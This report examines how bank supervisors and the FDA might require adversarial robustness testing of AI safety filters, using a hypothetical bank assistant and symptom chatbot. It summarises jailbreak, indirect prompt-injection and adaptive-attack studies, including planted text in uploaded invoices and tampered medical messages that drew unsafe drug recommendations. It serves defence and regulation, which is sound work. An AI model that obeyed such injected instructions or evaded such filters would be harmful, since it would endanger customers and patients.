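# How sector regulators might require robustness testing of AI safety filters

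## What is an AI safety filter, and what would make one robust?

An AI safety filter, often called a guardrail, is software that checks the inputs or outputs of a large language model and blocks, rewrites or escalates whatever breaks a policy. Banks, hospitals and makers of medical software put these filters around chatbots that talk to customers, patients or staff. The filter is separate from the model, which developers also train to refuse harmful requests. But retraining a large model takes a lot of data, computing and time, and Kang, Chen and colleagues argue in *POLY-GUARD* (2025) that it adapts poorly to policies that keep changing. A small external filter is easier to adjust. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, can buy or download one. Kang and colleagues compared 19 filters from organisations including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and IBM.

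Some people will try to get past a safety filter, and its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps working when they do. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical software and several federal agencies supervise banks. These regulators have reason to ask for evidence of robustness, but the evidence means little unless it is clear what the filter does and what counts as a failure.

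### Two running cases

Case A is a bank's customer assistant that answers questions about accounts and products and can use tools to freeze a card or set up a payment. It handles 2 million conversations a month, and in 0.5% of them (10,000) someone tries to get past the filter. These figures are hypothetical and chosen for easy arithmetic.

If the filter fails, the assistant might reveal another customer's details, misdescribe a product, recommend an unsuitable investment or start a payment that nobody authorised. Financial firms already work under rules about most of this. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists duties that apply to investment firms: marketing must not mislead, recommendations must suit the client, and confidential information may go only where the rules allow. The paper covers investment management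 and capital markets, and notes that banks may have overlapping or further concerns. The regulators interested in Case A are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which divide the supervision of US banks. Michael Hsu, Acting Comptroller until February 2025, wrote for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that leading institutions typically treat consumer-facing AI as higher risk.

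Case B is a patient-facing symptom assistant. It may explain symptoms in general terms and suggest where to seek care, but it must not diagnose beyond its scope or give dangerous dosing advice. A failure could injure someone directly. A patient might take a toxic dose, or stay home with a heart attack because the assistant named a harmless cause. The FDA would care if the assistant counts as software as a medical device, which means software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device.

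### One message, step by step

Suppose a customer in Case A asks to move $500 into savings and also asks whether the bank's bond fund is a safe place for the rest.

An input check examines the message first. In Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the filter tests the message against every policy the deployer has switched on, running the tests in parallel to reduce delay. If the filter finds a violation, the customer gets a preset refusal, and the deployer pays for the check but not for a model call. An input check can also edit a message instead of rejecting it, for instance by masking an account number.

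A message that passes goes to the model with the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and often documents the system has looked up, such as the fund's fact sheet. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists a separate check for those documents and another that keeps a multi-turn conversation on its permitted course. Input and output checks are the most common.

The filter then checks the draft answer. If the model has called the bond fund risk-free, the filter can replace the whole answer with a refusal. If the answer contains a stranger's phone number, the filter can mask the number and let the rest through. Some filters examine only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a filter that judges each answer together with the request that produced it, because an answer can look harmless until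 someone reads the question.

When a model proposes a $500 transfer through a payments tool, the transfer needs an action check. This check examines the tool, the amount and the destination before the call runs, and then the result that comes back. It matters more than the wording of any reply because a completed payment, unlike a bad sentence, may be hard to undo.

Finally, the deployer may send doubtful cases to a person, who is a bank agent in Case A and a triage nurse in Case B. People can also review the logs later. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that monitoring lets a deployer spot attempted and successful attacks, and then ban the user or fix the weakness.

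AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters. The updates apply automatically, and AWS advises customers to keep testing. This will matter to regulators because a bank that tested its filter in March may be running a different one in June without having changed anything.

### Kinds of filter and what they cost

Keyword rules, the oldest kind of filter, search text for listed words or patterns, such as the format of a card number. They are quick and easy to audit, but they match words regardless of their meaning, so a rule that blocks the word "overdose" also blocks a frightened parent's message asking for help with a child's overdose.

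A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe. It infers the policy from those labels and, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, never receives the written policy as input. Changing the policy therefore requires retraining the classifier.

A second language model can instead judge the message against the written policy, often giving its reasoning. The deployer can then rewrite the policy in an afternoon, and a compliance officer will value the written reasoning. But OpenAI's technical report (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, its filter of this kind, says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and that the policy-reading model is slow and needs a lot of computing power.

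Prices for the three kinds differ by orders of magnitude. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured rules and trained classifiers in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) gives prices for models that act as judges in contact centres, which is not quite safety filtering but is close to Case A's line of work. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) lists AWS's ready-made content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 units of text. If each conversation in Case A has five exchanges, and the bank checks every message and answer once, it needs 20 million checks a month.

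| Kind of filter | Added delay per check | Price per million checks | Case A's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | under 1 ms | close to nothing | close to nothing |
| Trained classifier on a rented server | 3 to 67 ms | $0.17 to $13.54 | $3 to $271 |
| AWS content filter | not given | $150 | $3,000 |
| Second language model as judge | 0.4 to 1.6 s | $100 to $2,000 | $2,000 to $40,000 |

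These figures are rough. The rented-server prices assume a machine that is never idle, and they leave out the staff who look after it. AWS charges by units of up to 1,000 characters, so long messages cost more. Its European price list, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, has a higher rate of about €0.26 per 1,000 units, though word filters are free. The cheapest judge also had the lowest of the three agreement scores that the contact-centre study compares. It scored 0.38 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, while two general-purpose models scored 0.56 and 0.64.

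Still, even the most expensive option in the table costs two cents a conversation, and delay is the harder constraint. An input check runs before the model starts work, as *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out, so the customer waits for all of it. Two checks of 1.6 seconds each add more than three seconds to every exchange. The slowest requests can also take much longer than the average. One small classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 53 milliseconds on average but more than 325 milliseconds for the slowest 1% of requests, a delay that a caller on a voice line might notice.

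Engineers have two main ways round this. One is to make the filter faster: *RealGuard* (2026) reports 57 milliseconds for its design, against 792 for a filter of the same size that writes out its reasoning. The other is to stack filters. Cunningham and colleagues ran a lighter check on all traffic and passed only about 10% of it to a filter that uses more computing. Together with other improvements, this cut computing 5.4-fold compared with running their full-strength filter on everything. A later version replaced the lighter check with a probe that reads the main model's internal signals, which raised the saving to more than 40-fold. A bank that rents its model over the internet could not add such a probe itself, because it has no access to those signals. Filtering can still use a significant share of computing at scale. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing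 in some of its recent launches.

### Error, evasion and hidden instructions

A filter can fail in three different ways, and a test for one may reveal nothing about the others.

Ordinary errors happen on honest input. For example, a filter might block a fraud victim's question about how card fraud works, or an output check might miss an interest rate that the model has misstated. *COGNIT-Guard* identifies the wrongful blocking of legitimate but sensitive questions as a critical failure in regulated fields, and Case B consists largely of such questions. NIST's account of attacks excludes this kind of inaccuracy.

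In evasion, usually called a jailbreak, the user deliberately words a request to get an answer that the deployer has forbidden. Hsu gives the example of someone telling a bank's model to hand over the account numbers of its top clients.

Hidden instructions come from a third party, in an attack called indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text in a document, web page or email that the model will later read, and the model may follow it as though the deployer had written it. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The user has done nothing wrong and, as NIST observes, is often the victim. In Case A, the planted text might be in an invoice that a customer uploads for payment, and an input check that covers only what the customer typed would miss it.

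Error and evasion also differ statistically. A bank can estimate ordinary error from a random sample of last month's conversations, and the estimate should hold next month if customers ask much the same things. Attackers search for inputs the filter gets wrong and reuse the ones they find, so their inputs are not a random sample. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure of how well a filter resists them. In Case A, 99.5% of conversations contain no attack, so a filter that never blocked anything would be right about 99.5% of the time.

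### Measuring robustness

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result. At 1%, Case A would suffer 100 successful attacks a month. The wrongful block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks. At 1%, the filter would block 19,900 legitimate conversations a month. If the same filter stopped 99% of attacks, two thirds of the conversations it blocked would be legitimate, and any staff who reviewed blocked conversations would spend most of their time on ordinary questions.

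Either rate is easy to improve at the expense of the other. For example, a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their filters to block about 0.1% of a public collection of chats before testing them against attackers. On real traffic, their earlier system had refused 0.38% of requests, which they say limited its practical use, and the new one flagged 0.05%. If those rates held per conversation in Case A, the earlier system would affect roughly 7,600 customers a month and the new one roughly 1,000.

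An attack success rate also depends on what counts as success, whether testers attack the filter alone or the whole system, and how many attempts they make, none of which a single percentage shows. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unfiltered model's answer did; a stricter or looser threshold would give a different rate. Testing the whole system may give a lower rate than testing the filter alone, because the model may refuse even when the filter misses the attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

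Tests also differ in what the tester may learn during the test. A static test uses a fixed list of attack prompts, written without reference to the filter being tested. It is easy to run, and anyone can repeat it. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the filter responds and changes approach. The attacker may be a person or, as in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), another language model that reads each reply and revises its next prompt. The choice of test can change the result considerably. Across a set of prompt-injection defences around one small model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found an average success rate of 21.7% for the best static attack and 41.8% for the best adaptive one.

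Nobody can show that any filter withstands unlimited effort by an attacker with unlimited access. NIST notes that no mathematical proofs of security exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, and that detection filters are themselves open to attack. Robustness therefore has to be defined against particular attackers. A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what access they have and how hard they will try. A filter is robust, in a sense that a regulator could check, if adaptive attackers of the kind in the threat model seldom succeed while the wrongful block rate stays acceptable for the service.

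Deciding how strong an attacker to assume is partly a matter of judgement. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who know the model's inner workings, attackers who receive its probability scores, and attackers who see only the final output. They assume ample computing power in every case, to learn whether a defence works at all rather than how long it delays someone. A deployer might reasonably start from what its own users can do. In Case A, the attacker is a customer, or a thief with a customer's login, who wants money, other people's data or an embarrassing screenshot. This attacker sees only the assistant's replies and can keep trying until the bank locks the account, so limits on the number of attempts are part of the defence. Case A's threat model also needs to include the outsider who plants text in an invoice.

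Case B's attacker is more likely to be a patient who wants a dose that the assistant will not give, and who has no special skill and will not keep trying for long. Error and evasion are hard to tell apart here. A worried father whose question about his child's medicine is blocked will reword it, perhaps three or four times, until a version gets through. He means no harm, but he is doing what an adaptive tester does, and the answer he gets may be dangerous. Case B would therefore need adaptive testing even if nobody set out to attack it.

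## How well do today's filters hold up in banking and health care?

The better general-purpose filters detect most openly harmful requests, but they miss much of what would worry a bank's compliance department and do worse when attackers adapt. The strongest published results come from filters that cover a single subject.

### Recognising a financial violation

In April 2025, Gehrmann and colleagues, most of them at Bloomberg, tested how well four open filters recognise unsafe financial content: Meta's Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. Trained participants tried to get AI systems to produce violations of financial rules, and at least three annotators labelled most of the results. This produced 10,400 inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, 772 of them unsafe. The team ran each filter on this collection twice, once with its standard instructions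 and once with instructions that also described the financial risks.

Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy, and recall is the share of violations that the filter flags. On inputs, precision was high (0.79 to 0.97) but recall was only 0.02 to 0.35, so even the best set-up missed about two thirds of the violations. On outputs, precision was at most 0.47 and recall at most 0.25. The input precision is also inflated because more than half of the inputs were unsafe, compared with 0.5% of conversations in Case A.

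Several of the misses would matter to Case A. Recall ranged from 0 to 0.41 on inputs involving personal information and from 0.01 to 0.24 on confidential disclosures. "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a stock-market fund, got past almost every set-up. A bank whose assistant may not recommend investments would see a problem with that question, even though most people would not.

Adding the financial risks to the filters' instructions helped only to a limited extent. Subject experts wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should block, to measure wrongful blocks. Six of the eight set-ups blocked fewer than 1% of them. ShieldGemma with expanded instructions had the best recall on violations, 0.35, but it also blocked 32.8% of the ordinary questions. At that rate, Case A would turn away about 650,000 legitimate conversations a month.

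Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that these filters learned their developers' categories in training and cannot easily adapt to new ones. Llama Guard 3 also did poorly on a category it should already cover, remarks that could embarrass a firm in the press. The Bloomberg team measured an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.34 on these remarks, while the filter's developers report 0.94 on their own test. The study predates gpt-oss-safeguard, so it did not test whether a model that reads a policy does better.

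Kang and colleagues tried many more filters on a different kind of test. For finance, they took rules from sources such as the US Treasury, the OECD and FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. They used language models to write examples that broke each rule, on subjects such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering, along with safe examples on the same subjects. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86.0% of the violations, the most of any filter. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, the smaller ShieldGemma and OpenAI's text moderation tool caught none. The study covered eight domains, but health was not one of them.

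Recall has to be read alongside the wrongful block rate. The last column below estimates that rate from the published scores as 2R/F1 − R − 1, where R is recall. The formula assumes that safe and unsafe examples are equally common, as the test's design intends.

| Filter | Financial violations caught | Safe examples blocked (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 83% | 74% |
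| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 77% | 1% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 76% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 61% | 47% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 53% | 12% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0% | no estimate possible |

Llama Guard 2 comes close to Granite Guardian in recall, but it also blocked about three quarters of the safe examples. Those examples touch on sensitive subjects by design, so a bank's ordinary customers would set off fewer false alarms.

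The scores here are much higher than those on Bloomberg's test, partly because the filters differ and partly because this test is easier. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 caught 49% of the violations here and 22% of those in Bloomberg's test. Anyone can see that money laundering is wrong, but it takes knowledge of the rules to spot an improper investment recommendation. A filter that a bank bought for its high fraud score could still let bad investment advice through.

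Training a filter on the subject seems to help. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for finance, health and law, which a team from KakaoBank and the Korean university KAIST trained partly on the technical vocabulary of those fields. One example uses the word "haircut", which in finance means a cut in the value that a lender assigns to an asset. A general filter may not detect that a question about hiding haircuts is about misleading investors. On 2,275 examples labelled by experts, ExpGuard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on answers. The training and test examples came from the same process, which probably favours ExpGuard.

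Newer general-purpose filters have also become better at catching general harms. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested each filter on 100 harmful exchanges per category. In the privacy category, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 98% and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 93%, while OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 46%.

### Deliberate evasion

All of these scores come from fixed lists of examples, many of which the filter's makers could have seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available filters on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and the other 145, nearly all attacks, were new. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate filter overall, with 85.3% of its verdicts correct, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

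The many harmless prompts in the public set did not inflate the first figure much. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all harmful prompts, which works out at about 90% of the harmful public ones. The 57-point drop is also too large to be chance, because the margin of error on the new prompts is about eight points. The filter may have been trained on the public prompts or learned their style, or the new prompts may be harder because their harmful purpose is less explicit. Young accepts that the study cannot separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a high score on a public test gives deployers only weak evidence of how well a filter will catch new attacks.

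Young also suggests that the filters whose scores fell least might suit deployers who expect new attacks, but that advice looks doubtful. Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drops and the best scores on new prompts, 51.0% and 49.7%. But they judged only about 65% of harmless prompts correctly, so some of their success may come from blocking many prompts, harmful or not. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B seems a better compromise, with 46.9% on the new prompts and 88.0% on the harmless ones. A 12% error rate on harmless conversations would still affect nearly 240,000 of them a month in Case A.

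Two of the filters sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict on it. NVIDIA's Nemotron filter did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Young considers this especially dangerous. In most deployments, though, the customer never sees the filter's own text, so the risk depends mainly on what the system does when it receives no readable verdict. A system that treats a missing verdict as approval would let the message through.

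Small settings also affected accuracy. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template that wrapped each prompt. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and a bank that changes the template needs to test the filter again.

Young's attackers could not react to the filter. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared static attacks with adaptive ones, which are adjusted to the defence, on assistants that use tools in four simulated settings, including banking. On the small model Qwen3-4B, static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and adaptive attacks 41.8%, counting only the most successful attack on each of seven defences. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 12.4% for static attacks to 23.9% for adaptive ones.

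Part of that rise is unrelated to attackers learning to beat a defence. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. With no defence, the best static attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 46.2% of cases and the best adaptive attack in 57.5%. Cases that were harder to defend and stronger attackers might therefore account for about half of the 20-point increase.

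But the averages also hide how badly the two filters among the seven defences did. PIGuard, which inspects whatever the assistant reads, looked excellent in static tests on Qwen3-4B, where the best attack succeeded 5.7% of the time. An adaptive attack succeeded 50.0% of the time, and the choice of cases could hardly explain so large a jump. With PromptGuard, the other filter, the attack success rate rose from 31.2% to 57.5%, the same as with no defence. In one static test PromptGuard stopped every attack, but the rate at which the assistant completed the user's own task fell from 46.0% without the filter to 19.5% with it. In Case A, that would leave customers' bills unpaid because somebody had planted text in an invoice.

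The study's own defence kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10% on both models. But it works by retraining the assistant's model, which a bank may be unable to do if it rents the model.

Kang and colleagues also found that most filters remained vulnerable to optimised attacks, although they were more resistant on the most severe risks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers had defeated twelve published defences.

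### False alarms in health conversations

General filters differ widely in how much of a health conversation they flag. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three filters on 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's filter marked 2% of the annotated items as unsafe, ShieldGemma marked 1%, and Llama Guard 3 marked 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard 3's flags came from a single category, "Specialized Advice", which covers specialised medical, legal or financial advice. Flagging such advice might be a sensible default for a general chatbot, but it would block much of the service's ordinary work in Case B and could block a plain explanation of how a savings account works in Case A.

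A filter with one clinical job can do much better. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a tool from the health technology company Verily that looks for signs of a mental health crisis. On Verily's own set of 1,800 messages, it missed nine crises and raised seven false alarms. It also beat filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Recall was lower for eating disorders, at 88.0%, with 15 cases missed. Verily ran the tests itself, and people in crisis usually aren't trying to get past the filter. Still, the results suggest that a hospital could reasonably expect few errors on honest messages about a well-defined danger.

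### Red teaming in medicine

The large medical studies test attacks on language models without a deployer's filter in place, so their results show what a filter would have to stop.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) used automated attackers to test 15 models. The robustness test, which included a sixteenth model, used 100 medical exam questions that each model had answered correctly. An attacking program altered each question for up to five rounds, stopping if the model got it wrong. The median failure rate was 94%, and OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest, at 69%. The team then tested the six strongest models on 192 open-ended health cases, and failure rates exceeded 70%.

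The 94% figure exaggerates the danger to patients. Some of the alterations are more like logic puzzles than anything a patient would type, and Pan and colleagues rate the clinical plausibility of those as low. Their privacy test is more worrying because it needed no trickery. They wrote 81 requests that a model could not fulfil without breaching health privacy rules. The models failed on 86% when asked directly, and on 67% when instructed to obey US and European privacy law. These results give hospitals little reason to rely on a line in the system prompt to protect patient data.

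In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) reported much better results than Pan's. The team, from the company John Snow Labs, gave 11 models 690 clinical scenarios and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984. The results differ largely because the tests were designed differently. Pan's attackers kept trying until an attack worked. Feier's scenarios included misleading details or left details out, but they were fixed in advance, and an answer could earn partial credit.

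Averages in the Feier study also hide severe failures on individual scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. Two other models also had zeros. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and never scored below 0.53, but it also served as the automated judge, which may have helped it. Clinicians reviewed about 10% of the answers. Most of their corrections concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions, where the judge had overrated sympathetic answers that left out an urgent step. An automated output check in Case B could make the same mistake.

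A patient may also be the victim of someone else's attack. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated a third party who tampers with a patient's messages. Across 12 scenarios and three small commercial models, 102 of 108 tampered conversations led to an unsafe recommendation, compared with 4 of 108 untouched ones. The researchers then tested three flagship models on one scenario, in which a pregnant patient must not receive thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. The models recommended it in 14 of 15 trials. Fifteen trials of one scenario are too few to give a precise rate, but enough to show that a deployer should not count on the model alone.

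The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may score differently, but repeating the tests is cheap. Pan and colleagues put the computing charges at $8 to $12 for 100 robustness questions, $10 for 415 tests of bias, $5 for the 81 privacy requests and $10 to $15 for a test of invented or false medical claims. The whole set costs roughly $33 to $42, so a maker could run it after every update.

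Testing costs more in staff time than in computing. Suppose the maker of Case B ran Feier's 690 scenarios and had clinicians check 10% of the answers. At an assumed five minutes per answer and $150 an hour, the review would cost about $860. Writing good scenarios would probably cost more. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios for the Feier study, and a hospital would need some that fit its own service.

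### Anthropic's weapons filter

The best-documented filter from a leading laboratory is the one Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in a bounty programme attacked successive versions, looking for a single method that would get the models to give detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The team recorded a high-risk vulnerability whenever a method produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight.

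An earlier version of the filter had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or one for every 53,000. A version that judged question and answer together had two in 226,000, or one for every 113,000. A two-stage version that needed less computing power had about the same rate, with five in 569,000. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final version, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. That version also had the 0.05% flag rate. No filter in the banking or health studies comes near this combination of resistance and few false alarms.

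Even so, a bounty's results depend on who takes part. No participant found a method that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

The definition of success also suits weapons better than banking. Getting full answers to two of the eight questions does not count as a high-risk vulnerability, but a thief in Case A needs only one payment. Some attacks on Anthropic's filter also made the model less capable. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This drop matters to someone who needs expert help with a weapon, but a less capable model can still send $500 to the wrong account.

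False alarms might also become more common when these filters are used in banking and health care. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so a weapons filter seldom receives borderline questions, but questions about medicines and doses are routine in Case B.

### What carries over to Cases A and B

None of these studies tested a bank's or hospital's assistant as it would be used, with the filter, the model, the tools and the limits on attempts all in place. Multiplying their separate results gives a failure rate for the whole system only if the model's weaknesses are unrelated to the filter's. For example, if a filter misses 65% of attacks and the model, tested separately, gives in to half, the estimated failure rate is about a third. The true figure could be higher, because an attacker who sees the replies can search for wording that gets past both.

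For Case A, the Bloomberg results are the closest evidence on how filters handle bad investment advice, though they concern capital markets and not retail banking. They suggest the bank should expect an off-the-shelf filter to miss most such advice until its own tests show otherwise. Anthropic's approach, a filter trained on one narrow subject and attacked for months, might work for blocking a few outcomes, such as promises of guaranteed returns.

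Filters are less suited to protecting confidentiality. Instructions for making a nerve agent are forbidden to everyone, but an account balance is forbidden only to people who do not own the account. The same words may be allowed for one user and forbidden for another, so a filter that reads text cannot decide by itself whether to block them. The bank would do better to prevent the assistant from retrieving other customers' records. Payments are likewise better controlled by fixed limits on amount and destination, which do not require a filter to detect cleverly worded text, something PIGuard and PromptGuard failed to do.

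Unlike the general models in the medical studies, Case B should never recommend treatment, which makes it easier to filter. An output check that blocked every recommendation of a prescription drug would have caught the thalidomide and opioid answers in Lee's trials. It would have missed the answers that recommended red ginseng to patients with conditions such as cancer or bleeding, because ginseng needs no prescription. If the check worked by looking for drug names, it would also block the answer to a patient who asks whether her oxycodone is making her constipated.

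## How does the FDA check medical software, and would it catch a weak filter?

Suppose the filter in Case B blocks a mother's question about extra acetaminophen for her feverish child, but the assistant names a toxic dose on her third wording. The FDA would learn of this weakness before launch only if the assistant counted as a medical device and either the maker had tested reworded questions or an FDA reviewer had thought to ask about them. No FDA rule specifically requires that test, and many health chatbots never reach a reviewer.

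### Is the assistant a medical device?

US law defines a device mainly by its purpose, so software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authority only over software functions that fit this definition. One product can contain some functions that fit and others that don't. Case B's appointment booking would fall outside the definition even if its advice on chest pain fell inside it.

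The FDA judges intended use mainly by the maker's claims, though it can also look at how the product works and how the maker sells it. "Find out whether your symptoms need urgent care" is a medical claim, while "Learn about your body and build healthy habits" probably isn't, even if both describe the same software.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One is decision support for health professionals, if they can review the basis for a recommendation rather than having to trust it. The FDA revised its guidance on this in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will no longer enforce device requirements against a tool merely because it gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool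 meets the other conditions. A chatbot for nurses might benefit from this, but Case B cannot because its users are patients.

The Act also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. In 2024, the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users personal wellness recommendations, and it told MedTech Dive that it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. The agency has since loosened some limits on what counts as wellness. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the same outlet that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

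Case B's maker might also hope for enforcement discretion, where the FDA considers a product a device, or possibly one, but chooses not to apply the rules. The agency has long treated simple symptom checkers this way, including tools that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. Case B does a similar job by conversation. This treatment could change, because the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a new draft of the underlying policy as a priority. The agency may already be taking a stricter view. The consultancy Innolitics reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper places advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain near the top of its risk scale, even though such advice is only information.

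A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. If so, every generative health chatbot that American patients use reached them without FDA authorisation. Innolitics counts one exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions, which may be why the department does not count it. This design matters for Case B because an attacker who manipulates the model still cannot change those decisions.

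### Risk class and routes to market

The FDA puts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) or class III (high). The maker's route to market depends on the class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device, called a predicate, is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate |
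| De Novo | No predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus any special controls for this type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

More than 96% of AI-enabled devices go through 510(k), according to the American Hospital Association's comments in 24x7 Magazine's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That route compares a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate, which works poorly for a filter. An older symptom checker with a fixed questionnaire has no filter and can't be jailbroken. If Case B's maker named it as the predicate, the FDA could respond that the two are not equivalent because a language model raises new safety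 questions.

Case B would therefore probably need the De Novo route. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new type of device and can attach special controls that later makers of that type must also meet. So if the first patient-facing assistant had to pass an adaptive test, its competitors would too, but if the FDA asked only for a test on a fixed list of prompts, later applicants could cite that precedent. Levy Friedman says companies are waiting for the agency to clarify its demands because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

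### Verification and validation

A device maker has to check whether its product meets its written specification (verification) and whether a product built to that specification meets its users' needs in the intended use (validation).

Suppose Case B's specification says that the filter must block any answer recommending more than the labelled dose of a medicine. The maker verifies this by sending the assistant 500 dosing questions and checking the answers. To validate the assistant, the maker might have parents use it with realistic problems and have clinicians judge whether the parents got safe advice.

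The evidence for software as a medical device has three parts. The maker shows that the output has a sound clinical connection to the condition, for instance that certain symptoms warrant emergency care. Analytical validation shows that the software processes its inputs correctly and reliably. Clinical validation shows that the output achieves its purpose for the intended patients. Riskier software needs more evidence, and lower-risk software may not need a new clinical trial.

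A weak filter can pass all of this. If the specification does not mention people who reword blocked questions, asking 500 questions once each is enough to verify the filter. Parents in a validation study might reword a question, but they have little reason to keep trying when the study is designed to see whether ordinary users understand the advice. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, points out that acceptance criteria should follow from design requirements. Lenz finds that the main gap in the FDA's current thinking about generative AI is that the agency has not discussed how makers should write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

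The missing requirement for robustness testing could fit into the risk file that device makers already keep, which lists what could go wrong, how serious it would be, and what controls prevent it. ISO 14971, the international standard for these files, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as correct use. A parent who asks three times is surely foreseeable. Once the maker lists that case in the file, it has to show that the filter still works when a parent does this.

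### The January 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's most detailed advice on AI in medical software, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It describes what a maker should include in an application and how it should manage the device afterwards. The agency put the final version on its lower-priority B-list for fiscal 2026, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit, and did not publish it that year. On 1 October 2026, when the draft was 21 months old, the FDA moved the final version to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation, not a requirement.

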